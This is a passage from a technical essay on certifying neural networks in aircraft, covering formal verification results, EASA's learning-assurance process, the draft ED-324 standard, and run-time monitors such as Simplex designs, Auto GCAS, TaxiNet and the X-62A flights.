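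The comparison used 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations, each the size used to evaluate the original networks. In encounters at a constant height, each batch produced about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were closing vertically, all 100 batches together produced about seven, so at least 93 of them had none. A team that ran one batch would probably have concluded that those encounters were safe.

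### How far proof has scaled

Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. In VNN-COMP 2026, an annual contest in which the organisers run each team's solver on the same problems, three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within 116 seconds each. Some of those questions had originally taken days to settle, and the runs on others had never finished.

The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets of problems, up from 16 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged a little over two minutes per question.

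That percentage makes the field look better than it is. Almost a third of the questions concern tiny networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, and without them the share falls to 91%. Participants also vote on which problems go into the main track, and the vote may favour problems their solvers can handle. Results for individual problem sets are more informative.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
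|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
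| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the contest, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for that network. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the region $X$, and that number can be small for VGG-16 because some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change.

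The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, partly because they use smooth curved functions as well as ReLUs, and the curved functions are harder to enclose between straight lines. The people who set the questions had also removed the easy ones. Another solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions, but the set contains almost no images with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go undetected. The organisers penalised ACT for ten incorrect answers on other sets.

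The regions in these questions are small. For the vision transformers, each pixel may change by one brightness step out of 255. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 questions in another set, where a robot's camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a parked aircraft vibrates.

The vision networks are also small. The standard "base" vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the contest versions, which identify about 60% of images correctly. The contest's version of YOLO, an object detector, has a much smaller network at its core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a landing aid might use a camera with millions of pixels.

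Engineers can train networks to make proof easier, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps classified 84% of the test images correctly, and the solver could prove the answer stable for 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps classified 57% correctly, and the solver could prove the answer stable for 35%. These results are state of the art, but they are far below what a landing aid would need.

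Another approach is to replace the camera with a network that draws what it would see. One set of 60 questions concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images. The set's designers joined this network to a second one, which draws the view of the taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine solvers settled all 60 questions. But the proofs apply only to views that the second network can draw, and a real taxiway may look different.

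### ForMuLA

EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial problem in the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) project, which reported in April 2023. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings on aircraft for ground maintenance staff.

Engineers can write down sensible properties for this task. For example, a small error in a measurement should change the estimate only slightly, and the estimate should move in the expected direction as a bearing wears. Collins supplied VNN-COMP with networks for the same kind of task. Some of the questions about these networks allow between 2 and 16 inputs to vary by 5 to 40%, much more than one brightness step. Seven solvers settled all 62 questions in 2026.

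EASA concluded that formal methods can help show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended, and that this evidence can support several key objectives in its machine learning guidance. It also concluded that the tools need to scale better, especially to models with many inputs. The project did not recommend any particular tool. EASA passed the results to a larger research project, MLEAP, which used ACAS Xu as one of its test cases.

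This favourable conclusion concerns an easy case, because the network is small and its output doesn't control the aircraft. Even so, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), which covers the same kind of estimator, had to reduce questions about all possible inputs to questions about a representative set. Engineers then have to show that the set is representative, which is the same difficulty they face with test data.

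### Stable answers can still be wrong

Most proofs about vision networks are proofs of *local robustness*, which show that the network's answer stays the same for every input close to a particular example. If the network mistakes a motorway for a runway in a photograph, a solver may prove that it makes the same mistake in every slightly brighter or darker version. Even when the answer is right, the proof covers only inputs close to that one image.

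Defenders of proof can point to ACAS Xu, where several properties cover broad ranges of distance, angle and speed. This is a good argument for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs, but it is much weaker for images, because nobody has a complete written description of what a runway looks like. Katz and colleagues also defined a global form of robustness, in which a small change to any input may change the outputs only slightly, but they could prove it only for small networks.

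Local proofs are still useful as part of a larger body of evidence. A test shows that the landing aid gives the right position for one photograph, and a local proof extends that result to an enormous number of similar photographs.

### Rounding and solver errors

Most verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but flight computers store a limited number of digits. Each calculation can introduce a small rounding error, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. NASA's engineers had a similar mismatch on the F-15. Because of these rounding differences, a network proven to satisfy a property could still violate it when run on a flight computer.

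Solvers themselves use rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is too slow. Reluplex measures and corrects for its accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a sound result. VNN-COMP's organisers check counterexamples on one fixed software version, and they accept that another implementation might give a different verdict when an output is extremely close to the limit.

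Engineers can deal with much of this by leaving a margin. In the height-sensor example the output never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.2, so a rounding error in the seventh decimal place doesn't matter. Some solvers also include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran's method avoids part of the problem by running the network itself on a finite list of rounded inputs. If the aircraft used the same rounding and arithmetic, engineers would have checked the exact outputs it produces in flight.

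Mistakes in the solver are a more serious concern. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI system write the code. These counts probably miss some errors, since the right answer is often unknown. A wrong "violated" verdict is easy to catch because the solver must supply a counterexample that anyone can run, but a wrong "proved" verdict is harder to spot. Researchers are working on solvers that write out each proof so that a much simpler program can check it, and the organisers hope to require this eventually. For a level A function, such a check would be more useful than a faster solver.

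### From the network to the aircraft

The most serious objection is that a proof about a network may establish little about the aircraft that carries it. The collisions Bak and Tran found are strong evidence for this. Katz and colleagues had proved that several of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Those proofs were relevant to safety, but the complete system still steered aircraft into collisions.

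Formal-methods researchers would reply that this calls for larger proofs, since a formal method found these collisions so quickly. Bak and Tran included the aircraft's motion, the repeated advice and the switching between networks in their analysis, so they could check directly whether the aircraft would collide.

However, larger proofs depend on a model of everything outside the network. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second and left out wind, sensor noise, slow responses and intruders that turn. They describe an earlier analysis, of a simpler collision-avoidance system, that could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. It took 227 processor-hours, even though both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and the networks had half as many units per layer.

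No proof can cover everything an intruder might do, because a faster aircraft can force a collision if its pilot wants to. Engineers therefore have to choose limits, such as how sharply the intruder may turn, and prove safety within them. They also need measurements and flight data to show that real encounters stay within those limits.

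## The case for controlling how the model is trained

Very little of today's flight software has been proven correct. Regulators trust it because its developers followed a disciplined process that was likely to expose their mistakes. EASA and the joint SAE/EUROCAE committee want a comparable discipline for machine learning, in which developers control the data, the training and the tests as carefully as they now control requirements and code.

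EASA calls this *learning assurance*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that it covers everything developers must do to be sufficiently confident that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as well as required. A reviewer can't interpret a network's weights, but can ask where the images came from, who labelled them, and whether anyone trained on the test set. This approach still uses proof, as one of several kinds of evidence.

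### The W-shaped process for a runway detector

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the assembled software and the whole system. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. Developers first build and check a model on ordinary computers, then build and check the version that will fly.

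EASA partially applied its 2024 guidance to a camera-based landing system in a project with the company Daedalean. The hypothetical landing aid can go through the same process.

The engineers start with *requirements*. They describe who will use the aid and the conditions the whole system should handle, such as approaches to paved runways by day with at least five kilometres of visibility. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain. It uses operational design domain (ODD) for a more detailed description that applies only to the part containing the model, whereas carmakers use ODD for the whole vehicle. The landing aid's ODD would include things a pilot might never mention, such as the angle of the sun to the lens, the width of the runway in pixels and the blur from vibration, with the range of each and how often different values should occur. This step should catch missing conditions,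 such as a wet runway under a low sun, before anyone collects images. It produces a document linking the ODD's parameters to the system-level conditions they came from.

In *data management*, the engineers collect and label images that match the ODD, then divide them into sets for training, for checks during training and for the final test. They check for wrong labels, gaps and leakage between the sets. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 3,600 images in a two-minute approach, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the engineers shuffle all the frames before dividing them, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set, and the network can score well by memorizing the training images. Dividing the images by airport prevents this. The engineers record each image's origin and label, the results of the label checks, and a comparison of the images with the ODD.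 Judging whether the data are complete is harder, and was one of the subjects of EASA's MLEAP project.

For *training*, the engineers record the network's design, the loss and the settings. Two faults concern them most. *Bias* is error that remains on average however they choose the training images, perhaps because the network is too simple. *Variance* measures how much the answer changes when they train on a different sample. For one image, averaged over many trained networks,

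$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose five networks, each trained on a different sample, place the runway 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0 metres too far to the right. The average error is 2 metres, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 2, so the mean squared error is 6. A larger network might reduce the bias, and more training images would usually reduce the variance. The engineers keep the software versions, random starting values and results of every run so that another team could repeat the runs.

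In *model verification*, the engineers freeze the network and run it on the test set to find out whether it generalises. An overall score can hide a weakness. If 9,500 of the test images show full daylight and 500 show dusk, a network that is right on 99.8% of the daylight images and 84% of the dusk images still scores 99% overall. The engineers therefore report results separately for each part of the ODD. They also test the network on images with added blur and glare, and on images from outside the ODD to check that the aid rejects them. This step also includes the local proofs described earlier. If the network fails and the engineers retrain it, they should use fresh test images, because repeatedly choosing whichever network does best on the same test set is in effect training on it.

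*Implementation* turns the model into software for the flight computer. The main danger is that the conversion changes the model's outputs, so engineers record each change they make to the model and the largest difference in output they will accept.

They then repeat the tests on the flight computer, a step called *verification on the target*. They compare its answers with the original model's and measure memory use and speed. A network that takes 50 milliseconds on a workstation might take 400 on avionics. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft would fly 28 metres before the answer arrived.

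Finally, *integration* connects the software to the real camera, display and autopilot, which should catch faults that no part has on its own. For example, a camera mounted half a degree to one side would misplace a runway five kilometres away by about 44 metres. The engineers trace these test results to the system requirements, as they would on a conventional project.

The process specifies what developers must achieve but gives much less detail on how to achieve it. Werner and colleagues found no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use, so they devised their own way of deriving an ODD from a description of the whole system. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system that, like ACAS Xu, compresses its table of advice into neural networks. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. They acknowledge that their method meets only some of EASA's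 objectives and could not support a complete assurance case. Collision avoidance also has only a few measurable inputs, so its ODD is much easier to write than one for a system that uses camera images.

### From the trained model to flight code

The test results and proofs from the first half of the W concern the trained model $f$, but the aircraft runs a different program, $g$, which engineers produce from $f$. The evidence applies to $g$ only if $g$ keeps the model's meaning, a property engineers call *semantics preservation*.

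Small changes in the numbers can break it. Flight hardware often stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Consider a unit that calculates

$$\max(0,\; 0.24x_1 - 0.16x_2)$$

When both inputs are 1, the result is 0.08. If the engineers round the weights to the nearest tenth, both become 0.2 and the result is 0, so the unit switches off and passes nothing to the next layer. Real conversions round much more finely, but a network has many units close to the point where they switch.

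The order of the additions matters too. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 leaves 1. Processors that split a long sum into parts may add the numbers in a different order from the training computer. Differences can also arise before the image reaches the network. If the training software shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels and the flight software drops some pixels instead, the network receives images unlike any it was trained on.

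Engineers could require $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input, but this is often impractical on different hardware. The alternative is to allow a small difference $\varepsilon$:

$$|g(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the ODD}$$

If the trained model places the runway within 9 metres, and $\varepsilon$ is half a metre, the flight version is within 9.5 metres and still meets a 10-metre requirement. For a network that chooses between categories, the leading score could fall by $\varepsilon$ in the flight version while the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$. The flight version therefore makes the same choice if the lead is more than $2\varepsilon$, and engineers can separately examine the test images with a smaller lead.

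Establishing $\varepsilon$ is the hard part. Running the test images through both versions gives the largest difference only for those images. Engineers can instead calculate a bound that holds for all inputs. If a unit has $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, and rounding changes each weight by at most $\delta$, the unit's total changes by at most $n\delta$. With 1,000 inputs and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the bound is 1, which may be as large as the total. The real change is usually much smaller because some weights round up and others down. As with the interval bounds used in proofs, the overestimate grows from layer to layer.

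A team can avoid some of this by simulating the rounding during training, or by testing and proving properties of the flight version directly. Either way, the team must make clear which version each piece of evidence describes. Conventional software has a milder form of the problem, because a compiler can add machine code that engineers can't trace to the source code. DO-178C requires them to check such code at level A. But a compiler is supposed to preserve the program's meaning exactly, whereas engineers who round a network's weights change its calculations on purpose.

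### The draft standard

The committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would give manufacturers a common version of this process. SAE International and EUROCAE build it around the *machine-learning constituent*, which is one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. In the landing aid, this would include the network, the code that shrinks the images and the code that turns the network's output into a runway position. A mismatch in the image processing would therefore count as a fault in the constituent.

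Conventional methods still apply outside the boundary, so manufacturers do not have to replace all their standards because of one network. Engineers still do the hazard assessment, develop ordinary software under DO-178C, and treat failures of sensors, processors and memory as random hardware failures. The constituent can contain several conventional pieces of software and hardware, or form part of a single one.

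How a failure would affect the aircraft determines which objectives apply and what evidence the developers must produce. Because the first issue covers only up to level C, a manufacturer might be able to use it for a landing aid that only outlines the runway, but not for one that steers the autopilot close to the ground.

The first issue also covers only *supervised* learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stay fixed after training. It leaves out *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, as well as information security and human factors. EUROCAE currently aims to publish the standard by the end of 2026, along with separate reports on security and human factors. It expects reports on reinforcement learning and use cases in mid-2027. If both targets hold, the first manufacturers to use the standard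 will have to work without the committee's full set of use cases for about six months.

### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

The committee writes for engineers who develop systems. EASA also has to consider the people who use those systems, so it classifies applications by how the person and the AI divide the work. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

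| Level | Division of work | What a runway detector might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information without dealing with a user or contributing to a decision | Count runway images in the background |
| 1 | AI helps a person gather information or decide | Outline the runway for the pilot |
| 2 | AI makes some decisions or acts, under human oversight | Steer the approach while the pilot supervises |
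| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention | Land the aircraft on its own |

These levels are separate from the DAL, which depends on what happens if the function fails. Wrong advice can be dangerous if the crew has no time to check it, and an automated function can fail harmlessly.

EASA's first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, cover levels 1 and 2. EASA drafted them in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without right answers attached.

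EASA's conference paper explains what this framework means in practice. Under AI assurance, the landing aid's maker would have to show that the aid works safely within its declared conditions, with evidence about its data, robustness and performance in service. The maker would also have to give the pilot a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the aid and recover. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The ethical questions include fairness and the use of personal data, which matter more for a tool that assesses trainee pilots than for one that finds runways.

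The proposed rules therefore cover more than the draft standard. A manufacturer that followed ED-324 fully would still need another way to satisfy EASA on human factors, and the standard's first issue would not help with unsupervised learning. The FAA may also ask for different evidence. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the two regulators' policies as complementary but currently different, and suggests that the regulators either harmonise them formally or find a practical way for both to coexist.

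In the meantime, regulators can still set special criteria for a product, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) does in *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*. The CAA draws on EASA's framework and considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for learned systems, although the FAA expects its own general rules to be adequate.

EASA's second proposal will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation, which is a large job. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground handling and drone airspace.

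Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends EASA's technical guidance to level 3 AI, as well as to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA had noticed in 2024 that aviation's safety requirements were pushing some applicants back towards such knowledge-based methods.

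The anonymous blog *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) summarises the opening chapters. It says EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known limits. EASA would also let manufacturers gather experience through "shadow operations". For instance, the landing aid might run on ordinary flights with its answers recorded but hidden from the crew.

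Under the *net safety benefit* credit described in that summary, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. A function that needed level B might then need only level C, the highest level ED-324 covers. But the draft standard bases its limit on the result of the hazard assessment, so whether a manufacturer could use it for that function would depend on how the final texts fit together.

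### A good process and an unknown failure rate

Even if the landing aid's developers complete every step and keep perfect records, nobody could work out from those records how often the aid will misplace a runway. The records would show that the developers looked for errors in sensible places, but not how many errors are left.

Supporters of learning assurance can reply that critics are asking for a failure probability that aviation has never required from software. DO-178C assigns none, even to a level A program. The committee treats a deployed model in the same way, as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

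The reply describes the process fairly, but the analogy is weak in several places. If the gear horn fails to sound at 400 feet, the programmers can find the faulty line and correct it, whereas a learned system can meet its requirement and still be wrong at a known rate. The committee accepts this, describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". When a requirement includes an error rate, safety engineers need to know that rate to work out how the errors would affect the aircraft.

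Even an accurate error rate per image isn't enough to judge safety, because the same rate can be harmless or disastrous depending on where the errors occur. At ten images a second, one error in 1,000 images means one error every 100 seconds on average. If the errors are isolated, software that compares successive position estimates can discard them, but if they all occur at one airport with an unusual runway, every estimate on that approach may be wrong.

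Repairs are also less predictable. A programmer who corrects the horn can use traceability to find what else the change affects. Developers who retrain the landing aid with more dusk images change weights throughout the network, and its performance in fog may get worse. They can't tell from the record of the retraining, even a clean one, whether they have removed more faults than they introduced.

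Confidence in DO-178C rests partly on decades of flights with software developed to it and its predecessors. Learning assurance has no comparable record. Its individual steps make sense, but nobody yet knows how many dangerous errors get past all of them, or whether a stricter version would let fewer through.

Controlling the process is still necessary because test results and proofs depend on it. If near-copies of the training images leak into the test set, the measured error rate is wrong, and if the conversion changes the network, a proof may no longer apply. At level C and below, process control combined with good measurements of performance may be enough, because the consequences of a missed error are limited. The case is much weaker for levels A and B, where a developer would have to show both that the team looked for errors carefully and that errors are extremely rare.

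The missing failure rate would matter even more if the landing aid could get credit for a net safety benefit, because its maker would have to estimate that rate to show that the aid prevents more accidents than it causes.

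## The case for monitoring the model in flight

Many engineers at NASA, in the US Air Force and in industry argue that if nobody can verify a learned component, they should verify a simple monitor and a simple backup instead, and let the backup take over before a mistake does harm. They call this *run-time assurance*, and prefer it to relying on knowing the component's failure rate.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) warns that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A monitor that compares the aircraft's height with a limit is much simpler, closer to a landing-gear warning horn, and DO-178C already works for programs like that. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flights built on the same principle, in which safety software ran independently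 of an unassured autopilot, estimated the risk during the flight, and could start a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot.

### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

Most of these designs follow the *Simplex architecture*, which has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, that normally flies the aircraft;
- a monitor that compares the aircraft's state with its safety limits;
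- a switching rule that determines which controller is connected;
- a trusted backup controller, usually simpler and less capable.

Engineers must verify everything except the untrusted controller. The switching rule is the hardest part, because an aircraft can be within its limits but already impossible to save. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no limit, from *recoverable* states, in which the backup can take over and keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. A steep dive 100 metres above the ground may be admissible but not recoverable. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable.

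In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for using this pattern in drones. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that the standard's backers wanted the FAA to accept a monitor and architecture built to it as sufficient. A manufacturer could then keep changing the untrusted part after certification, for example by retraining a network, without recertifying the whole vehicle.

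Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly under run-time assurance, but he expects the monitor and backup to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

### Switching early enough, but not too early

Suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone that must stay above a minimum height, and the backup levels the wings and pulls up. The drone is descending at speed $v$. The monitor and switch need a time $t$ to react, and during that time the autopilot may steepen the dive with a downward acceleration of up to $a_d$. The backup then slows the descent at a rate $a_u$. If the measured height can be wrong by $e$, the monitor must act while the drone is still at least this far above the minimum:

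$$vt + \tfrac{1}{2}a_d t^2 + \frac{(v + a_d t)^2}{2a_u} + e$$

The first two terms are the height lost before the backup takes over, and the third is the height lost during the recovery. The table uses a delay of half a second, accelerations of 10 metres per second squared and a height error of 10 metres.

| Descent speed | Lost during the delay | Lost during the recovery | Switching height above the minimum |
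|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 11.25 m | 27.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 16.25 m | 61.25 m | 87.5 m |
| 50 m/s | 26.25 m | 151.25 m | 187.5 m |

An engineer who forgot the delay would set the switching height for the fastest descent at 135 metres, and the drone could end up 52.5 metres below the minimum.

Switching at 187.5 metres regardless of speed would be safe and very easy to verify. But the monitor would interrupt a gentle descent 160 metres before it needed to, and the drone could never photograph anything from 100 metres above the minimum. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in current designs. Engineers can calculate a fixed safe region before the flight, which makes the in-flight check fast, but this region is often much smaller than the true one.

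The computer can instead work out during the flight whether a recovery is still possible. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that such checks can remove the need to verify the backup beforehand. Before the untrusted controller's next command takes effect, the computer checks whether a safe plan would be available afterwards. If not, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s flown by neural networks avoided collisions under this scheme, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee then depends on the model that predicts the aircraft's path, and on the computer finishing the prediction in time.

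A third design, *filtering*, corrects commands instead of switching between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues' filter chooses the command closest to the one requested that satisfies every safety constraint. For the drone, a simple constraint might limit the descent each second to one fifth of the height above the minimum. At 100 metres above the minimum, a requested descent of 15 metres per second passes unchanged, and at 50 metres the filter reduces it to 10. The descent slows smoothly, without a sudden handover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* favours Simplex for small computers because filters can chatter (make rapid back-and-forth corrections) and designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify formally.

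### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The best service evidence for a trusted recovery comes from the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that collisions with the ground are the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. Hard manoeuvres can make pilots faint or lose track of which way is up. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) treats this fixed manoeuvre as a standard example of a Simplex backup.

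The US Air Force has flown the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system responds to a dive in the same way whether the cause is an unconscious pilot or a faulty neural network, so the design should carry over to learned controllers.

The record is less informative about how often the system would be needed. Pilots seldom fly at the ground by mistake, but a badly trained network might do it on every flight, and each recovery is another chance for the monitor or backup to fail. A count of lives saved also omits unnecessary pull-ups. The system's task is also easier because terrain is mapped and doesn't move.

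### TaxiNet

Boeing's TaxiNet is a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how it works. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional program turns these estimates into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

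Cofer's team paired the network with monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline in other ways. The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from GPS. A second finds the painted line in camera images with conventional edge detection, and takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors and is used when neither of the others is available. It is useful only briefly, because a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration would put its position estimate out by 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds.

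The monitors feed a program that issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The program predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now, and intervenes before that point leaves the safe area. It includes a slow command because halting can be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft may be about to land. At a lower speed the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network has time to improve its estimate. The team generated both this program and the one that selects a monitor from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

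To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both simulations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no rates of missed or needless interventions. The simulations show that the design can catch a gross fault, but a network that is occasionally and slightly wrong would be a harder test.

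The monitors also depend on one another. The camera monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the two estimates is better. If edge detection picks up a tyre mark or the wrong painted line, the error could spread to all three.

If GPS measures the distance from the centreline accurately enough to overrule TaxiNet, why not steer by GPS alone? The usual answer is that a monitor can be less precise than the component it checks. Knowing the position to within a few metres may be enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway, but not to follow the centreline smoothly. A less precise monitor works as long as the hazard lies well outside normal operation, and a narrow taxiway leaves less margin.

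Cofer's team later applied the same approach to collision avoidance. In Cofer (2023), *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route for a test aircraft. The run-time assurance software predicts both routes and the intruder's path, then selects a plan that stays well clear. The demonstrations again included a deliberately defective network. A solver also found that in one situation the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum allowed distance, a fault that nobody had planted.

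### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental controllers in flight. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, learned agents from two military research programmes flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. One programme belonged to DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights under that programme by September 2023, including nose-to-nose dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

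Hobbs and colleagues describe how the X-62A's test system restricts the experimental controller to part of the F-16's normal range of flight, which leaves room to recover. If the aircraft crosses any of several fixed limits, called safety trips, the controller disconnects and the ordinary F-16 controls return. A safety pilot can also take over at any time. NASA had protected its F-15 in much the same way, but the learned agents on the X-62A flew the whole aircraft and had been trained by trial and error in simulation.

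DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights, though the agents behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. The limits mattered because engineers had no proof that the agents' behaviour would carry over to a real aircraft. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials called the later results impressive but withheld details such as wins and losses. The flights show that a team can safely experiment with a learned pilot it has not verified, but not how the safety trips would perform without a trained person ready to step in.

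Singletary and colleagues tested a more sophisticated safeguard, called Guardrails, on the same aircraft. It repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated recovery stays well inside the limits, the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, the system blends in more of the backup's commands until the backup has full control. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, a pilot tried to break limits on g-force, height and position, and the system kept the aircraft within all of them.

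No learned agent flew in those tests. In simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A. A hostile human pilot is a demanding test, but a network may issue commands faster than a person can move the stick, or change them more abruptly. Flying Guardrails with a learned agent would be a natural next step.

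### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor of height or position reacts only when the aircraft nears a limit. Other monitors try to catch the cause earlier by detecting inputs unlike the training data. For the landing aid, such an input might be an image of a snow-covered runway when every training image showed bare tarmac. A typical detector compares the image, or the pattern of activity it produces inside the network, with what the training images produced, scores the difference, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Cofer's TaxiNet design used such a detector to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping.

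The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass. At ten images a second, that threshold would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the landing aid reacted only to five alarms in a row, and alarms were independent, false alarms would fall to about one in 90 hours. But alarms on neighbouring images would often occur together, so the actual rate would be higher. Waiting for five images also adds half a second to the delay in the switching calculation.

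Miss rates are harder to use, because each applies only to the unfamiliar images the testers chose. A detector that rejects nearly every photograph of a city street might still accept most images of snow-covered runways. Engineers can measure its performance on snow once they have thought of snow, but then they could also add snow to the training data. They cannot measure a miss rate for conditions nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for having a detector.

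*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver with more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals are consistent with a single position. In the vision system, the network outputs each feature it finds in the image with an uncertainty estimate, and the monitor checks whether the features are consistent with one another.

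Suppose the landing aid finds the four corners of the runway. They supply eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation require only six numbers, so two are left over as a check. The monitor finds the position that fits best, then compares each remaining discrepancy $r_i$ with the network's stated uncertainty $\sigma_i$:

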